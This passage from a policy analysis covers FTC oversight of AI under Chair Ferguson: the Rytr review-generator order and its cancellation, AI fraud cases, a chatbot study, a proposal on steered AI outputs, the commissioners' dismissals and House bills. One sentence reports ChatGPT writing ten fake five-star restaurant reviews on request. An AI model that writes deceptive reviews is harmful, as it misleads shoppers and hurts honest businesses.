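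Twenty-four subscribers each used the tool to generate more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 83,000 for moving and packing services, and another generated more than 39,200 in December 2022 for "replica" designer handbags and watches. A customer who signed up with a business email address generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

The FTC brought two charges against Rytr. The first, under the means-and-instrumentalities theory, accused it of supplying customers with a tool for deceiving others. The second called the service unfair because fake reviews would cause shoppers to waste money and honest businesses to lose sales. Shoppers could not tell the reviews from real ones, and the agency said the tool had "no or de minimis" legitimate use. But the FTC did not allege that anyone had posted a review written by Rytr.

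Rytr had already withdrawn the tool when the FTC announced the case. It agreed not to sell any service dedicated to writing reviews or advertised for that purpose, but could keep its other templates. The FTC announced no payment.

Several advocacy groups wanted tougher terms, such as requiring Rytr to assess the effects of its AI services, but the Democratic majority refused. The FTC (2024) told industry critics that the case was "narrowly focused" on its facts and that simply offering a review generator did not break the law. The commissioners finalized the order on 16 December 2024 by a vote of 3 to 2.

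### The Republican dissents

Ferguson (2024) traced the means-and-instrumentalities theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. A manufacturer had falsely labelled its clothing as wool and sold it to shops that knew the truth. The Court held the manufacturer responsible because the labels gave the shops a means of deceiving their customers. Later cases applied the theory to boards made for illegal lotteries and misleading marketing material for pyramid schemes.

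Ferguson thought Rytr's tool was unlike any of these, because it made no false claims and an honest customer could use it to draft an honest review. He argued that under the FTC's theory, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would also be liable. He accepted that a supplier of a product with lawful uses could be liable, but only if it knew or had reason to know that the buyer would use the product to break the law. The FTC had recently accepted a similar limit. After businesses objected to its proposed impersonation rule, it rewrote the part about suppliers to cover only those who knew or had reason to know of the misuse.

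Ferguson also thought the case threatened free speech, because it punished a company for a product that helps people write. He wrote that Congress had not given the FTC power to regulate AI and that the agency should not "bend the law to get at AI". He supported the DoNotPay settlement because DoNotPay itself had made the false claims.

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, focused on unfairness. She wrote that the test requires proof of harm and that the FTC had only speculated about it. She said the agency assumed customers posted Rytr's drafts unchanged, although the tool offered up to three versions to compare. She added that a draft could save time or remind a dog owner to mention shedding. She thought a complete ban on review tools went too far even if Rytr had broken the law.

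Holyoak also objected to testing new legal theories in settlements, where no judge reviews them closely but other companies may still change their behaviour. This is a good criticism of the Rytr order, and it also applies to Rite Aid. But her demand for proof of harm would have been much easier for the FTC to meet in Rite Aid, because the agency had identified customers whom employees had searched or ordered to leave.

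### The FTC cancels its order

Ferguson and Meador, by then the only two commissioners, cancelled the order on 22 December 2025 after a review the AI Action Plan had called for. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the plan. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) quotes lawyers who found that the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a few times in 25 years, nearly always to modify it.

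Their reasoning, in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, largely follows the dissents. They found that Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material for others to use, that its tool was not inherently deceptive, and that the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known customers were using the reviews unlawfully. The unfairness charge failed because the FTC had not shown a likely injury or properly weighed the benefits. They concluded that an order that corrected no violation could not help consumers and therefore placed an undue burden on AI innovation.

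The commissioners misdescribed the complaint on one point. They wrote that it "acknowledges" lawful uses of the tool, including making an editable first draft. The paragraph they cited mentions only "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews" that the tool writes quickly and with little effort. Elsewhere, the complaint alleges that the tool has no significant legitimate use.

Rytr consented to the cancellation of its order, so the FTC did not have to issue a formal notice and wait for an answer. Nobody in the proceeding had a reason to defend the order. Holyoak's complaint about settlements therefore applies to the cancellation too, since neither the order nor its cancellation went through a contested case.

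### Does the FTC need a posted review?

The law does not strictly require a victim. As Consumer Reports (2024) argued in support of the original order, the unfairness test covers practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury. The word "likely" would have very little effect if the FTC had to wait for a victim every time.

The usage figures are also stronger evidence than Ferguson and Meador allowed. Ferguson and Meador described some users as having generated "hundreds or even thousands" of reviews, but the complaint gave figures in the tens of thousands. The subscriber interested in replica handbags and watches averaged one review every 68 seconds, day and night, for a month. Nobody edits drafts at that speed or has that many shopping experiences to describe. The reviews may never have been posted outside Rytr's website, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for generating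 them.

Consumer Reports pointed out that the tool left users little room to enter their own experiences, so an honest reviewer would have had to delete most of the invented details and start again. Truth in Advertising (2024), another consumer group, added that Rytr appeared to market its services to businesses and professional writers. A business has more use for many favourable reviews than a customer who wants help writing one.

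All this makes a good case against Rytr's heaviest users but a weaker one against the tool itself. The complaint omits how many people used Rytr to write only a few reviews, and what they did with them. Without that information, the FTC could not show that legitimate use was negligible. The FTC had the text of at least some reviews, so it could presumably have searched for them online. Finding even a few would have answered the dissenters' best argument.

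The dispute over knowledge is closer than either side suggested. Ferguson first wrote that a supplier must know or have "reason to know" of the misuse, but he ended by arguing that the government must show the supplier "knew". Consumer Reports argued that Rytr met the weaker requirement because Rytr's own records showed thousands of reviews for the same products. That is plausible, especially for the business whose name matched a subscriber's email address. But the complaint does not show that anyone at Rytr had looked at those records before the FTC investigated.

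Consumer Reports offered a better theory than the one the FTC emphasised. It compared Rytr with Qchex, an online service that let people create cheques on any bank account without verifying that they controlled it. The FTC successfully sued Qchex for failing to take reasonable precautions against fraud. By this reasoning, Rytr's mistake was to let subscribers generate unlimited reviews for one business without monitoring them. A limit would have been easy to add and would not have affected honest users. The FTC made the same kind of argument against Rite Aid, and it avoids Ferguson's pencil problem because a pencil maker has no easy way to stop forgery. The comparison is imperfect, since Qchex had led to actual fraud, but it would have supported a narrower order than a ban.

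It would also give the FTC a way to treat general chatbots differently. ChatGPT wrote ten fake five-star reviews of a restaurant in Washington when Consumer Reports asked for them. The group thought OpenAI should take some precautions, but recognised that policing every possible misuse of a general system costs more and could block useful work. The software industry feared the agency would not draw such distinctions. The trade association SIIA's *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) warned of a "chilling effect" on the whole AI industry.

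In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr*, Ben Winters called the cancellation "a green light for scammers" and said it signaled to Americans that fake reviews were acceptable if a technology company used AI to make them. That goes too far, because a business that posts fake reviews still breaks the law, including an FTC rule issued in August 2024. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the decision as a shift from the makers of such AI tools to the people who post the reviews.

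That approach spares honest software companies but makes the FTC's job harder. Truth in Advertising had warned that even regulators find it nearly impossible to tell fake reviews from real ones. The agency would have to find the businesses responsible one at a time, while restricting Rytr could have stopped many of them at once.

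## Oversight of Andrew Ferguson's FTC since 2025

The Rytr reversal came out of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which instructed the FTC to review its past orders and the investigations it had begun under President Biden, and to seek changes to any order that unduly burdened AI innovation. Ferguson had already started a broader review. In May 2025 he told a House appropriations subcommittee that the agency had "raced a huge amount of material out the door" at the end of the Biden administration. He said he would change whatever he found unlawful or inconsistent with the new administration's priorities, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations for 2026* (2026).

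Republicans had complained about the FTC's mission statement throughout Khan's tenure, but Ferguson gave it little attention. When he described the agency's mission to senators in April 2026, he left out the old phrase about not burdening legitimate business. His caution about AI is easier to see in the cases he has chosen to bring.

### Fraud cases and a chatbot study

Ferguson wants to punish companies that lie about AI or use it to defraud people, but not to regulate the technology itself. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that the FTC was enforcing consumer law in the AI industry "but not against AI qua AI" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). He was most concerned about companies that sell products built on AI models and exaggerate what those products can do.

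The case against Workado, announced in April 2025, fits that description. The company advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, but the FTC alleged that the tool was right only 53 per cent of the time on general text. In August 2025 the agency sued Air AI, which sold software that it said could replace human sales staff. According to the FTC, some small businesses lost as much as $250,000. Both cases are similar to those Khan brought in Operation AI Comply.

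Ferguson also came to see uses for rules, which he had criticised as a minority commissioner. In May 2025 he told House appropriators that the FTC was enforcing the impersonation rule, one of those he had criticised, to win civil penalties from scammers. At the Senate hearing, John Curtis, a Utah Republican, asked him why he had not withdrawn two rules on earnings claims that the FTC had proposed in Khan's last weeks. Ferguson replied that he usually could not get victims' money back under Section 5 alone, but "with a rule I could".

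Khan had defended rules on similar grounds. Curtis replied that a rule aimed at fraud also threatens honest companies, which cannot count on every future chair to show restraint. Ferguson promised that any new rule would deal only with fraud. That seems a good compromise for AI business schemes, since a seller with evidence for its earnings claims would have little to fear.

The FTC has been slower to act on AI products that may cause harm without being falsely advertised. In September 2025 it opened a 6(b) study of companion chatbots, ordering seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they protect children. Ferguson told senators in April 2026 that the agency was still receiving documents and would eventually publish a report. He preferred to study the technology before deciding what to enforce, rather than start with major cases.

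Because of that caution, Congress has to write chatbot laws without the FTC's best evidence until the agency's study produces results. At the same hearing, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Meador which powers the FTC lacked for protecting children from chatbots. Meador said it was difficult to list them and that the study would help the agency find out.

### The proposal on state AI laws

Ferguson's distinction between policing fraud and regulating AI was hardest to maintain on state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the FTC 90 days to issue a policy statement on AI and Section 5. The statement was to explain when Section 5's ban on deception overrides state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI outputs.

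The FTC announced a proposed statement on 1 July 2026. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, it warned that companies that "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states risked deceiving consumers and facing federal enforcement. The Colorado law had banned "algorithmic discrimination". Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed it.

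*The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller 2026), published in Techdirt, explains the FTC's theory that customers expect the most accurate answers available because AI companies market their products as helpful. Under this theory, a company that steers answers towards some other goal without telling customers is likely deceiving them.

This theory would fit some cases well. If a company advertised a chatbot as a neutral guide to medicines but secretly made it favour one manufacturer, it would mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. But the theory works less well against state discrimination laws, for two reasons.

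One argument against using the ban on deception to set aside a state law is that a company can obey both the state and the FTC by disclosing what it has done. If it discloses that it adjusts its hiring software to comply with state law, employers who buy the software know what they are getting.

Reducing discrimination can also make a system more accurate. For example, a state law that made Rite Aid fix its unreliable matches in Black and Asian neighbourhoods would have both changed and improved the system's outputs. Some adjustments reduce accuracy to make results equal, but the FTC would have to show that in each case.

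Fentonmiller also objected that the proposal identified no false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that it ignored Supreme Court decisions protecting speech in new media. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

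Ferguson had made similar objections in his Rytr dissent. The proposal would have the FTC judge how companies may adjust their models' answers, which is hard to reconcile with his promise not to become a general AI regulator. Bilirakis's complaints about policy statements and guidance under Khan apply at least as well to this proposal.

### The dismissed commissioners

No Democrat was left on the Commission to dissent from the proposal, because President Trump had dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Slaughter and Bedoya, on 18 March 2025. He wrote that their service was "inconsistent with my administration’s priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. The FTC Act allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

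Eight days later, Bilirakis's subcommittee held a hearing on online harms, and the Democrats invited Slaughter to testify. Bedoya sat behind her. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Democrats at House Hearing* that Pallone found it "extraordinary" that Republicans would hold the hearing while ignoring the dismissals. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, pointed out that most bills to protect children online depended on a strong FTC to enforce them.

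Republicans mostly avoided the subject. Cammack criticised Democrats for bringing politics into the hearing. Bilirakis told Pallone he was open to discussing an oversight hearing on the dismissals. Bilirakis and Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the full committee, preferred to talk about passing a children's online safety bill that year. Pallone did not believe the bill would become law.

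Slaughter made the best argument for why the subcommittee should care. She said that a minority commissioner's only real power is to speak out, so removing her would not change Ferguson's control of the agency, but Congress would hear less about what he was doing with it. She quoted an interview from the day before the dismissals, in which Ferguson said that dissents were useful when an agency exceeded the law and that he had written more than 400 pages of them.

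Her main AI example was Snapchat's chatbot. In January 2025 the FTC had referred to the Justice Department a complaint about the chatbot's harm to children, and she said no commissioner still in office had supported the referral. She asked whether a one-party FTC would protect children from AI. Republicans began the chatbot study, which includes Snapchat's owner, on their own, and that answers part of her question. But the FTC isn't accusing any company of wrongdoing in the study, whereas the referral could have led to a lawsuit.

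The Rytr reversal supports her argument better. Members of Congress could read two detailed Republican dissents from the original order, but when the FTC cancelled that order, no colleague was left to point out the mistake in its decision to do so.

Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. The Supreme Court let her removal stand in September 2025 while it considered the case, and ruled for the president in June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). Bedoya had already left the case to take other work.

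Ferguson supports the result on democratic grounds. He told House appropriators that nobody had elected him and that an official with so much power should answer to voters through the president. Steny Hoyer, a Maryland Democrat, replied that commissioners who can lose their jobs over a decision will not judge cases independently. Ferguson is right that the old system made it hard for voters to hold commissioners responsible. But voters can judge a president's FTC only if they know what it is doing, and dissenting commissioners were one of the main sources of that information.

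By April 2026, Ferguson and Meador were the only commissioners left. Holyoak had become a federal prosecutor in Utah, and a presidential nominee was awaiting confirmation.

### Ferguson before other committees

Ferguson appears not to have testified to Bilirakis's subcommittee since becoming FTC chair in January 2025, though he has answered questions from the House Appropriations Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Khan testified to the subcommittee within weeks of taking office, but the Democrats who then controlled it did not call her back in their remaining seventeen months.

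House appropriators questioned Ferguson on 15 May 2025. David Joyce, the Ohio Republican who chaired the session, asked how AI was changing fraud. Ferguson said it could "supercharge" some schemes and that friends of his had received calls from scammers imitating their relatives. Khan had given much the same answer two years earlier. Ferguson added that many scammers work abroad and have little fear of civil lawsuits, so the government also needs criminal prosecutors and ways to stop the calls.

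Joyce also worried that a single company might dominate AI. Ferguson promised to watch for threats to competition, but he thought it equally important that regulators not act too early. He said that by the time they understood the technology, "it will have changed". This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against Section 5, whose tests do not depend on how a product works.

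Ferguson wanted to cut the FTC's staff by roughly a tenth, from 1,221 to about 1,100. Hoyer repeatedly asked him how many people the agency needed for its work. Ferguson answered with the number it could afford and said that moving staff away from rulemaking would make up the difference. But he also told Joyce that enforcing the Take It Down Act would require specialist investigators and lawyers, and a separate computer system.

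The Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on 15 April 2026 was its first FTC oversight hearing with commissioners since August 2020, according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces First FTC Hearing in Nearly Six Years* (2026). Cruz acknowledged that the hearing would give Democrats a chance to ask a Republican administration hostile questions, but said that oversight was the Senate's job.

Cruz's questions about AI were mostly about Khan's FTC, which had drafted a rule on AI and algorithmic pricing but never published it. He asked what the agency's economists thought the rule would cost. Ferguson said the details were privileged but called the preliminary estimate "staggering". Cruz cited reports that the cost would exceed $65 billion over ten years.

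That figure is little help in judging whether the rule was a good idea. Neither man gave an estimate of the rule's benefits, and outsiders cannot check the analysis while the FTC keeps it private. Even a costly rule could be worthwhile if it prevented greater losses. Ferguson should publish the analysis if he wants Congress to rely on the estimate.

Democrats were more interested in companies that use personal data to charge customers different prices. Jacky Rosen of Nevada complained that Ferguson's FTC had ended a public comment period on the subject three months early. Ferguson replied that the agency had investigated the grocery delivery company Instacart, which then dropped a pricing experiment. Rosen asked whether it was deceptive to use a person's data to set their price without telling them. Ferguson declined to answer a hypothetical question and said staff were considering a policy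 statement.

Eleven weeks later, the FTC proposed to treat undisclosed steering of AI answers as likely deception. Oddly, the agency took a position on steering before undisclosed personalized pricing, which can cost shoppers money directly. It probably addressed steering first because the White House had asked for a statement on AI outputs.

Kim and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Ferguson about such influence. He said nobody in the administration had told him to bring or drop a particular case. When Markey asked whether he had discussed specific investigations with the White House, Ferguson said only that he had discussed "policy questions" with its advisers.

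### New duties from the subcommittee

Bilirakis's subcommittee has done more to write laws for the FTC than to question its leaders. In December 2025 it forwarded a group of children's online safety bills to the full committee. One, the SAFE Bots Act, would require chatbot companies to tell minors they are talking to an AI, and the FTC would enforce it. Another, the AWARE Act, would have the agency produce educational material about chatbots for families and schools.

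On 22 July 2026, three weeks after the FTC published its proposal on state laws, the subcommittee held a hearing on consumer protection. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie and Bilirakis Announce Hearing on Legislation* lists twelve bills on subjects including recycling claims, ticket bots and app stores, but none has AI in its title. The witnesses included a technology think tank and a trade group for consumer brands, according to the committee's Democrats in *Hearing on "Legislative Proposals to Strengthen Consumer Protection in a Changing Marketplace"* (2026).

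The subcommittee later forwarded five of those bills by voice vote. The most relevant to AI fraud is the Strategic Task Force on Scam Prevention Act, by Rob Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican. It would put the FTC at the centre of a group of agencies working against digital scams. FedScoop reported that a senior Democrat questioned whether a weakened FTC could do this work.

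The task force would suit the problem Ferguson described, because the FTC cannot prosecute criminals or regulate phone networks. But coordinating other agencies takes staff, which the FTC has been losing. The subcommittee could have asked Ferguson how he would do this with fewer people before giving him more work.

In the same session, the subcommittee forwarded the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which is industrial policy more than consumer protection. The bill would promote American AI models that anyone can download and would publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

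Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the bills would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

Some AI companies were asking for safety regulation and for antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit AI development. In September 2026 Ferguson doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A year earlier, he had told House appropriators that big businesses often propose regulations they can easily meet but smaller rivals cannot.

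His suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could also protect their profits. But the two requests are compatible, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, and either a law or a joint agreement would address that. Congress could limit an exemption to specific safety measures and have the FTC monitor it. The House Judiciary Committee would probably lead work on such a bill because it handles antitrust law.

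Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The House elected in November 2026 takes office that day, and the majority party will choose the subcommittee's chair. Schakowsky did not seek re-election, so the panel's Democrats will need a new leader whichever party wins the majority. The chair chooses the witnesses and could call Ferguson to testify without a new law.
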